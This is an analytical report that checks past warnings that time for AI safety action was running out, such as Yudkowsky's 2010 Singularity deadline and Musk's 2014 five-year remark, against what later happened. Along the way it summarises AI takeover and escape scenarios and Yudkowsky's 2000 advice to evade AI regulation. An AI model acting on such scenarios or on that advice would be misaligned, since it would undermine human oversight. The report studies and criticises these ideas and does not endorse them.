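# Past claims that the window for AI safety action was closing, and how they fared

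## What it means to say the window is closing, and how to check it

On 31 October 2024, the AI company Anthropic published the policy statement *The case for targeted regulation*, which asked governments to act on AI within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". The eighteen months ran out at the end of April 2026.

Warnings that the window for AI safety action is closing go back to about 2000. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. It includes technical research, such as methods for making an AI pursue the goals its developers want, as well as laws, treaties and company rules. People in the field have repeatedly told one another, and later told governments, that little time was left for this work, and several named a year. Enough of those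 years have passed to compare the warnings with what happened. New deadlines keep coming, and someone who hears in December 2026 that two or three years remain might reasonably ask how earlier warnings turned out.

### The parts of a window claim

A window claim is a statement that some way of making AI safer will soon stop being available. A complete one has four parts: who must act, what they must do, by when, and what they lose if they don't. Anthropic, for example, said governments had to pass narrowly targeted rules by spring 2026 or risk "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" later. Speakers tend to leave the loss vague, though it is the part a checker needs most. Anthropic warned that late laws might be bad, not that governments would be unable to legislate after the deadline.

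Other sorts of claim often get mixed up with window claims, usually as premises for them. The examples here are invented.

- An arrival claim gives a time by which a dangerous or transformative AI capability will exist: "By 2035 an AI will be able to run a large company with no human staff."
- A lead-time claim says that work must start now because it takes longer than the time left: "Learning to control such an AI will take fifteen years, and we have ten."
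- A political-opportunity claim says that governments can act now but will soon be unwilling or unable to: "Parliament could pass a licensing law this session, but after the election the industry will have too many friends."

Many arrival claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An arrival claim is a reason to hurry only when combined with an estimate of how long the work takes. If the capability arrives in year A and the work needs L years, the latest safe start is A − L. If arrival is in 2035 and the work takes fifteen years, it had to start by 2020, so anyone who makes the lead-time claim in 2025 is saying that people are already late. An arrival date that is ten years too early also gives a deadline that is ten years too early. Political-opportunity claims depend instead on elections, lobbying and public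 attention, so they can be right or wrong regardless of whether the arrival date is right.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people should plan around the point of no return, the moment after which they can no longer change the outcome much. Most people who hear of an AI deadline probably picture the day something terrible happens, but the point of no return may come years before any visible catastrophe. Kokotajlo had career choices in mind. A plan that takes many years to produce results is a bad plan if it will be too late by then, and it may be too late well before any AI holds political control.

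The post gave three examples. In the first, a developer keeps a superhuman AI locked inside its own computers, nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals will soon build and release their own. Conquest of the world might still be years away, but no time remains to persuade the rivals. In the second, fairly weak AIs spread through the economy and earn so much money that political resistance to any slowdown becomes too strong. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and public debate has become so tribal that no government will listen to a warning about AI. Only the first example involves a system close to AGI. In the other two, the window closes because of changes in politics and public debate, so a claim that it is closing can come true before any predicted date for AGI. Kokotajlo added that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already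 have begun.

A commenter under *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, and offered a falling ball as an example. The last moment to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on the net used to catch it. A falling ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so a net that holds at speeds up to 9.8 metres per second must catch it within one second of its release, and a net that holds at twice that speed has two seconds. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the post had tied the idea to a particular "we" with some present amount of influence to lose. The commenter still doubted that influence in the real world is simple enough to have an identifiable last day.

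The objection seems right, and it helps with checking past warnings. "Is it too late?" can't be answered until someone says what it might be too late for. For each warning, the obvious choice is the action it asked for. A checker can often find out whether that action was still possible, such as whether a legislature could still pass the law. It is harder to tell whether humanity as a whole has passed its point of no return. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could end governments' ability to restrain AI development and concludes that it may be difficult or impossible to know when that ability ends.

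### Three questions for every case

1. Did the predicted danger arrive by the date?
2. Did the people addressed take the requested action by then?
3. Could they still take it afterwards?

The warning was a false alarm for the stated period if the danger did not arrive, and premature if the option was still available when the date passed. If the people addressed did not act, they missed the deadline.

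The same deadline can be both "missed" and "premature", because "missed" means that the people addressed didn't act by then, while "premature" means that the warning set the deadline too early.

| Did they act by the date? | Could they act afterwards? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Missed, and the warning was premature |
| No | No | Missed, and the warning was right |
| Yes | Yes, had they waited | Met, but the warning was premature |
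| Yes | No | Met, and the warning was right |

The two rows with a "yes" in the first column require guessing what would have happened if people had waited, so successes are harder to judge than failures.

Climate policy offers a practice case. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looked back at a *Nature* essay called "Three years to safeguard our climate", in which seven prominent figures set targets for 2020. They wrote that unless emissions fell after that year, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". The world did not meet the targets, so it missed the deadline. Whether the claim was also premature depends on which option was supposed to be closing. If it was cutting emissions, the claim was premature, because governments could still cut them in 2021. If it was staying within the Paris limits, the claim is much harder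 to call premature, because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time and every year of delay uses up some of what the limits allow. The checker should therefore write down the option before looking at the outcome.

### Where scoring gets hard

Many window claims have no date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which gave advice on rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), contains the sentence "Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely." No event could prove that wrong. An undated claim can't be premature and has no deadline to miss, so it belongs in neither tally. It may still be checkable if its author says what would close the window. Barnett names the spread of AI hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models, and an observer can track all three without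 a date.

Some warnings prevent what they warn of. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes the standard example from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the glut never comes, and perhaps the price even rises a little. The forecast was false, though the economist's reasoning was sound. Harel insists that the growers' belief is essential. The prediction has to change the outcome by leading people who believe it to act differently.

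That gives a fair test for AI warnings. Anyone who credits a warning with preventing a danger should be able to point to people who believed it and did something they would not otherwise have done. Without this test, anyone whose prediction failed could claim that the warning prevented the danger. It also helps to ask whether anyone took the requested step, because if nobody did, that step cannot be why the danger didn't occur.

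Options also tend to become gradually harder to carry out rather than impossible. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, quotes David Collingridge's 1980 argument that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is young, and that once the need is plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

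In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that at the current rate warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. Headline writers took the early end of that range and announced that there were twelve years left to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argues that this created an illusory "cliff-edge", since the harms of climate change are more likely to come slowly and unevenly. Asayama and colleagues feared that policymakers would move the benchmarks to gain time, and that the public would turn cynical once the date passed without a disaster.

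The parallel with AI is imperfect because some AI windows could close abruptly and for good. Once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, for example, nobody can recall the copies. But after the predicted deadline for a law or treaty has passed, governments will often still be able to adopt a weaker version or, with more difficulty, the original one. In those cases, the warning was partly right and partly premature.

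### Warnings that nobody would survive to score

If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be around to score it. Any list of past warnings that living people compile therefore contains no fatal hits, however great the danger was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how far this could mislead. ("Anthropic" here refers to the effect of there being observers at all, and has nothing to do with the company.) Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives such a catastrophe. Given that people are here to ask, the probability that it happened is

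PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. On this reasoning, survivors who estimate the risk from their own history will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in historical records for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects that conclusion, because a long survival is itself evidence that the risk was low, and this evidence cancels the bias. Similarly, anyone who sees a coin land tails a thousand times in a row should think heads very unlikely. People on Earth could never have found a fatal eruption in their own past, while a Martian who had watched the Earth throughout could have seen one. But both have the same record, so both should draw the same inference from it.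 This is the better argument, because what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, not on evidence they could not have had.

But Thomas's result depends on a long run of tosses, and there are few AI deadlines. Suppose there had been ten, each with an independent 10% chance of ending humanity. People would have survived all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so their survival should not reassure them much. If each deadline had carried a 50% chance, the probability of surviving all ten would be about one in a thousand. Surviving ten deadlines would therefore nearly rule out a 50% risk each time, but it would shift the odds between a 10% risk each time and no risk by less than a factor of three. A reader who agrees with Ćirković and colleagues would treat survival as even weaker evidence.

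This problem doesn't arise for closings that kill nobody. When a bill fails or a treaty conference collapses, people are there to record it, so if past warnings of such events mostly proved premature, that is good evidence about the next warning. Kokotajlo's point of no return is an intermediate case, because people would be alive to record it but might not notice it.

### Which warnings

No complete list of AI warnings exists to sample from, so the cases below are well-known public statements from people and organisations with some standing in the debate. Most carry a date, and most are old enough for events up to December 2026 to show, at least in part, whether they were right. People remember some warnings because they came true and others because critics found them ridiculous, but they probably forget a dull warning whose deadline passed unnoticed. The share of premature warnings among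 famous cases is therefore a poor estimate of the share among all warnings.

Researchers have already checked past warnings about health and environmental risks. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies, all about correct early warnings that governments had failed to act on. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. Only four were false alarms. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Depending on whether they had read only the 2001 volume or only the critics, a reader would have thought early warnings were always right or mostly wrong.

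The count of four is open to dispute. Responding to an earlier version of the audit, Cox (2007) called the exercise an excellent idea in *Regulatory False Positives*, but objected that it used a mixture of questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as "real". An auditor who chooses criteria case by case can get almost any total. This report therefore applies the same three questions to every AI warning and leaves the verdict open where the evidence is unsettled.

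## The Singularity Institute's 2010 deadline

The earliest deadline in this record was for building a powerful AI, not for restraining one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, announced it on New Year's Day 2000 to a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan proposed a nonprofit to pursue that goal, and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000 with Yudkowsky as a research fellow. He later did as much as anyone to spread the fear that AI might kill everybody, which is why his critics still bring up the 2010 date.

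### Why 2010

The argument starts with nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in the 1980s as tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom, perhaps including copies of themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses as fast as they could, keep everyone else from getting them, and then turn to blackmail or attack. He thought that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack those limits. In his view, most of the Earth's population would probably die, and quite possibly all of it.

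He admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos". He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long the software for each would take, which is a serious gap in an argument meant to produce a date.

Yudkowsky next argued that only a better mind could prevent the disaster. He regarded human civilisation as unstable because sooner or later people would either destroy themselves or create an intelligence powerful enough to stop them. To see which kind of intelligence could come soon enough, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. By these estimates, uploading was too far behind nanotechnology to catch up, but AI was only ten years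 behind, and he thought money and talent could speed it up fairly easily.

Yudkowsky wanted people to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence for the next redesign. He said it had to be ready by 2010, and preferably by 2005. At the current rate the job would take twenty years, so by the formula A − L it should have started in 1990 and was already ten years late. To shorten the job, he proposed that volunteers write the core of the AI as open-source software. He expected businesses to adopt it as a programming tool, creating an industry that would grow as fast as the Web had.

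He described 2010 as "the probable deadline" for getting AI before something worse, but "not the most likely date" for success. Elsewhere in the same document he wrote that the deadline looked increasingly like 2005, and he proposed preparing survival stations in space in case nanotechnology came first.

As window claims go, this one is unusually complete, since it even spells out what everyone loses if the supporters of the Singularity fail.

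### How the estimates moved

The bleakest estimate dates from March 1999, when Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". The quotation survives in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a reply by another member of the mailing list, den Otter (1999). People sometimes retell the estimate as a 70% chance of extinction by nanotechnology. That goes slightly beyond the original sentence, which gives a chance of success and names no single cause of failure.

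He then moved his estimated date for nanotechnology earlier. In July 1999, in the list message *Re: IA vs. AI*, he still estimated 2015. By the time of the plan, reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments had persuaded him that the halfway point of his probability curve "may be 2010, or earlier". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 1999 essay that gives a more confident estimate, "no later than 2010". The plan is the better guide to the deadline, and it gave roughly even odds that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

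Yudkowsky's AI date moved even more. By October 2000 the institute's website put smarter-than-human AI "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but added that this was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". Yudkowsky sounded surer on the mailing list. In January 2001 another member remarked that his date had gone from 2035 to 2025 to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". The main reason he gave was that he had worked out "how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

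A year earlier he had written that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. When a reader asked where the design, money and staff were, Yudkowsky (2001) conceded in a second reply in that thread that he had not yet written down the design, found the money or hired any engineers. *Re: Posthuman Politics* (October 2001), apparently also by Yudkowsky, gave the estimate as a curve that assumed no nuclear war or similar upheaval.

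| Date of estimate | Nanotechnology | Smarter-than-human AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | War before 2015; 2003 at the earliest | 2020; 2006 at the most optimistic |
| July 1999 | 2015 | 2020 |
| January 2000 | 2010 | 2020 at the current rate; 2005–2010 as the target |
| October 2000 | none given | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 |
| January 2001 | none given | 2008, with a range up to 2020 |
| October 2001 | none given | Peak at 2008–2010, below 5% at 2005 and 2020 |

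### The verdict

The warning was premature. By 2010 nobody had built nanotechnological weapons of the kind Yudkowsky feared, and nobody has built them since. The supporters of the Singularity he addressed did not build a seed AI by the deadline, but they could still have done so afterwards. In 2011 AI could still come before nanoweapons, and as of December 2026 it still can.

The warning can't be credited with averting the war, because nobody took the step it called for. The fact that survivors can't observe their own extinction also matters little here, because they can look at the technology. In 2010, no laboratory had anything close to the machines that such a war would need.

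The institute's own forecast was about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so it needs to be judged separately. No such AI had appeared by 2008, 2010 or the outer limit of 2020. Each revision between 1999 and 2001 made the estimate less accurate. Of the dates his fellow list member recalled, only the oldest forecast, 2035, is still in the future.

### What went wrong

Yudkowsky read too much into laboratory demonstrations. Scientists had spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms and made chemical bonds by mechanical manipulation, and he took this as a sign that full nanotechnology was close. In the 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes, he recalled a graph projecting that the smallest material people could manipulate would reach the atomic scale in about 2035. He set the trend aside because new instruments had already reached that scale. But moving an atom with a microscope is far from making a machine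 that builds other machines. The essay also claimed that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would deliver nanotechnology "overnight", which may be true, but the hard part was finding that information.

He also misjudged what a few programmers could do. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to chip design, and he expected progress to come from brilliant hand-written code. The institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for writing it. Garfinkel points out that recent progress has instead depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 was more accurate on this point than his messages of 2001, because it correctly assumed that building a powerful AI would take an industry, although it was wrong about what that industry would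 do.

The third error concerned safety. In the March 1999 exchange, den Otter compared superhuman AI and nanotechnology to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys", and objected that Yudkowsky underestimated the AI and overestimated the nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that a superhuman AI might be kind, whereas self-replicating nanomachines certainly would not be. He thought there was almost no chance of a future with neither, so he argued that people should create the AI "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

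Some arithmetic shows how much this depends on the nanotechnology forecast. Let p be the chance that a new AI turns out benevolent, and h the yearly chance that a nanotechnological war kills everyone first. Suppose that a year's delay would allow some safety work, which raises p to p′. Waiting is worthwhile if

p′ × (1 − h) > p.

As an illustration, if p is 50% and h is 10%, the year's work has to raise p above 55.6%. If h is 0.1%, it only has to raise p above 50.05%. Yudkowsky believed h was high, so he favoured haste. With nanoweapons decades away or more, the same reasoning supports waiting.

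At first, he also seems not to have thought that programmers had much influence over p. In December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) had argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings would be bound by the same reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent people are wicked. Yet Bostrom made a milder version of the race argument in 2002, arguing that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that developing it early would shorten the dangerous period between nanotechnological weapons and adequate defences.

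The deadline also shaped Yudkowsky's view of anyone who might slow the work down. In the plan, he described a nightmare in which a board of directors lost its nerve at the last moment and demanded "unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to the science-fiction rules that forbid robots to harm people. He also proposed precautions that make sense only if delay is the greater danger. He wanted supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if opposition failed, and he suggested that the project might have to move to Australia or China.

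### From speed to alignment

His position began to shift within weeks of the plan's publication. *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, a March 2000 message by another list member (Fabulich, 2000), quotes him recommending a "Sysop Mind" with a chosen set of goals. He still saw a significant probability that something would override those goals, but he now treated them as something an AI's makers might select.

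In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length treatment of how to select an AI's goals (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and act in ways that benefit people and don't harm them. He wrote that failure could have arbitrarily large negative consequences, and that designers should assume they could not forcibly constrain such an AI. He now treated the design of the goals as a central engineering problem, whereas eighteen months earlier he had worried about directors who would meddle with them.

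His predicted dates did not change at the same time. The curve that peaked at 2008–2010 comes from October 2001, four months after *Creating Friendly AI*, so he came to see alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) as essential while he still expected superhuman AI within the decade. He also did not yet want governments to slow AI development. The table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* puts a minus sign next to both regulation and relinquishment.

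By 2004, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what the builder of an AI must solve first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a superhuman AI should aim for, Yudkowsky (2004) called that question the easiest part of the problem to explain and said the theory of how to make an AI do it was harder. Success required getting every critical stage right. The institute had not given up on building the AI itself, and Yudkowsky kept much of his confidence that a small group could do it. Garfinkel quotes a recruiting page, online by 2005, according to which the project might manage with only a few people if they were brilliant enough.

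Yudkowsky later disowned all of the early work. On his personal website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". That includes the plan, the mailing-list forecasts and *Creating Friendly AI*, where much of the turn towards safety took place. When the science journalist John Horgan later asked him about policy, Yudkowsky still thought time was short but no longer named a year. He spoke of working to "an unknown deadline", according to Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

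### Should the record lower trust in Yudkowsky?

In 2022, after Yudkowsky had declared human extinction by AI almost certain, Garfinkel worried that newcomers were accepting the estimate on trust. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he considered extremely high. He argued only that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

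Garfinkel called two of his examples fairly clear-cut, the nanotechnology forecast and the institute's forecast of its own success. He added others that he admitted were more disputable. In one, from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had imagined a small team with little computing power writing an AI that would soon transform the world. Others concerned arguments for AI risk that Garfinkel found weaker than Yudkowsky did, so readers will judge those examples largely by what they already think of the arguments.

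Garfinkel headed his list "some cherry-picked examples" and wrote that a fuller survey would "surely give a more positive impression". He also thought there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something in the post. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successful predictions. Because the examples were selected, they show that Yudkowsky has sometimes been wrong but can't be used to estimate how often.

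Several commenters objected to using such old material. One compared it to digging up a person's school essays, and noted that critics could do so only because Yudkowsky had published his views so openly. Garfinkel had granted that the example might be unfair, but kept it because Yudkowsky had been far more certain than most people, both then and later, that a new technology would soon bring doom. Garfinkel also complained that he had never seen Yudkowsky publicly take these misses into account.

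That complaint was partly mistaken. In a dialogue about AI forecasts, Yudkowsky had quoted his 1999 estimates as those of "a certain teenaged futurist" who was plainly wrong. He said in his defense that almost nobody attached probability distributions to forecasts in 1999. This may excuse the message of March 1999, but not the plan, because by January 2000 he was recommending "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". The probabilities he did give were overconfident. His earlier curve for nanotechnology had given a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, but the technology failed to arrive even in that wide range, and he had since moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

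The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a stronger objection in the comments. He argued that people who never say anything bold have no embarrassing forecasts to collect, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He suggested correcting for that, perhaps by halving the stated probabilities, and still giving the corrected view a good deal of weight, because Yudkowsky had been unusually good at spotting which ideas mattered. Garfinkel replied that thinking innovatively and giving reliable probabilities are separate abilities.

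Another commenter showed why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a human-made pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000, but if the chance is under 50%, it matters in more than half. Deadlines matter in a similar way, because a student choosing between a ten-year research career and immediate political work needs a reliable date. Garfinkel has the stronger case on dates.

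Yudkowsky's defenders can also point to later predictions that held up. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, lists a 2021 bet in which he gave a probability above 16% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and marks it as correct. This is modest evidence, since someone who gives an event a chance of about one in six still expects it not to happen, but he deserves some credit over anyone who gave a lower figure. Ngo put more weight on how strongly, over the preceding decade, the people around Yudkowsky had moved towards his view that AI was dangerous. Agreement among people who had read and admired him is weak evidence that he was right about the danger, and it has no bearing on whether he could predict the timing.

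## Warnings from 2010 to 2021 and the first audits of AI forecasts

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had stopped naming a year for the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AIs improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) said the institute did not know when it would come. It argued that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, so nobody could be very confident of seeing one within a few decades. Researchers had underestimated the problem before, most infamously in the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field.

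They still thought the work was urgent, because the first AI that could do AI research as well as people might become superintelligent "more rapidly than researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures". The measures would then have to exist beforehand, and since nobody knew when that AI would arrive, it seemed best to allow for an early date. This is a lead-time claim. In the formula A − L, the institute had replaced a wrong arrival year A with an unknown one. The new claim was more honest than the 2010 deadline but harder to test, because no passing year could prove it wrong.

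Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI drew nearer. They concluded that early effort should go into work "whose benefits will compound over time", such as theory on how an AI could rewrite itself while keeping its goals. They expected little from law because the benefits of AI and the competition to build it would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

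### Tallinn, Karnofsky and the case for waiting

The concession about learning became the main point of dispute a year later. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued by phone and email in May and June 2011 about whether the institute's research could do any good. In the published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. Karnofsky replied that this didn't sound unreasonable and wasn't a key point of disagreement.

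He objected that much technology still had to be developed before AGI, however soon it arrived. He thought building safety tools for it in 2011 was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He expected people to first build many powerful narrow AIs, programs good at one kind of task, that would make the early work pointless. For example, a "philosopher AI" might quickly rediscover everything the institute had found and go much further.

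Tallinn answered that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and that he felt like someone with a terminal disease who is looking for a cure. He argued that even if 2011 was not the ideal time to build the tools, doing nothing was much worse. He also objected that one can't assume a helpful narrow AI will arrive before the dangerous general one.

The disagreement comes down to a simple inequality. Suppose the safety work takes L years if it starts now, and L′ years if people wait d years for better tools. Waiting gets the work done sooner only if

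L − L′ > d.

Delaying a twenty-year project by ten years gets it done sooner only if the work then takes less than ten years. This inequality does not include the arrival date, so Karnofsky and Tallinn could agree about the date and still disagree about what to do. Karnofsky thought better tools would shorten the work enormously, while Tallinn saw no reason to count on that. The inequality also leaves out the option of having a few people start early to find out what the problem is while everyone else waits.

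Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call and had a different doubt. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or it might look so unlike what they imagined that their efforts to defuse it would set it off. He thought the most likely outcome was that the institute's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI wouldn't apply to what happened.

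Much of the later correspondence was about what the first AGI would look like. Karnofsky pictured something like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. The program would predict the results of possible actions and report the best one, leaving people to decide what to do. Tallinn thought it would be trivial to add a "master" program that carried out the suggestions. Karnofsky thought connecting the program to the car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

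Tallinn was closer to the truth on this point. The first chatbots fit Karnofsky's picture fairly well, since they answered questions and left the acting to their users. But companies soon connected the models to tools and sold them as agents that carry out tasks on their own. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the rise of these agents to 2025. That doesn't show that the institute's 2011 research was useful, because someone can foresee a danger correctly and still be too early to do much about it. Tallinn's two decades run until June 2031.

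### The 2012 audit

Neither Tallinn nor Karnofsky had any data on how well people predict AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) published the first systematic audit the next year. *How We're Predicting AI* analysed a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a time for the arrival of an AI with human-level abilities. Experts in relevant fields made 62 of the 95, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made the other 33.

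To compare them, Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the 50% date if someone gave probabilities. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. These choices involved judgement. Armstrong and Sotala published the data and invited readers to make their own estimates.

The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Seven of the 95 predictions, three of them by experts, were for dates after 2100. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, made by 21 of the 62 experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). A common joke is that AI is always twenty years away, which is soon enough to make the forecaster's work important but too late for the forecaster to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala took the cluster as weak evidence for the joke.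 They were more bothered that the experts' graph looked almost identical to the non-experts'.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, had formulated in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law failed. People sometimes quote the law as saying only that forecasters expect AGI within their lifetimes. The test doesn't settle that looser claim, because a prediction of AGI thirty years before the forecaster's expected death counts against the law but supports the looser version.

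Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised that the experts did poorly. Research on expertise shows that experts do well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and someone who predicts AGI gets almost none. AGI is also harder to predict if it depends more on new ideas than on hard work, because people can often estimate how long a large project will take but not when someone will have a new idea. Many forecasters assumed that AI would follow once computers became fast enough, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

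An expert's predicted arrival date for AI needs very wide margins of error. If two equally qualified people differ by fifty years about when AI will arrive, their deadlines will differ by as much. The 2010 deadline rested on one young man's estimates, and this evidence suggests a professor's would have been little better.

But the audit can't show how often AI deadlines prove wrong, because it covers claims about when AI would arrive, not when the window for safety action would close, and only 15 of its 95 dates had passed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found it suspicious that the failed predictions had put AI about as many years away as the later ones did. By 2012, though, a prediction could have failed only by giving too early a date, and predictions for the distant future could not have failed yet, so the similarity is weak evidence that the later predictions would also fail.

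A forecast can always stay twenty years away without being a mistake. A reader of a later essay by Yudkowsky illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before rolling the 1. The example also shows why a distant expected date is a poor reason to relax. If preparations take five rolls, the chance that a 1 comes up in that time is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even though the expected wait is twenty rolls. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to increase the uncertainty of any AI timeline therefore makes both a very early and a very late arrival more plausible.

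A second audit, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five well-known cases closely. The plan for the Dartmouth conference turned out wildly wrong, although by any reasonable standard it would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose criticism of the field proved very prescient, was an outsider whom AI researchers disliked, so anyone choosing between the two by credentials would have chosen wrongly.

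### Musk's five years, "10 years at most"

In mid-November 2014, a comment by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and an investor in the AI company DeepMind, appeared on the website Edge and then disappeared. He wrote, "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," and added, "10 years at most." According to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he wrote the comment but said he had meant it as a private email to the site's founder. Benson (2014), in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*, reported the comment on 16 November, so the five years ended in November 2019 and the ten in November 2024.

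Musk's comment is an arrival claim. He did not call for any action, so only the first of the three questions applies: whether the danger came by the date. The answer depends on what "something seriously dangerous" means, and readers immediately disagreed about that. *Musk on AGI Timeframes* (2014), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, preserves the comment and the argument over it.

On a strict reading, Musk meant a general AI that threatens people on a large scale. This reading fits his words best, because he wrote that he was not referring to narrow AI and wondered whether companies could stop bad "digital superintelligences" from escaping into the internet. No such AI had appeared by 2019 or by 2024.

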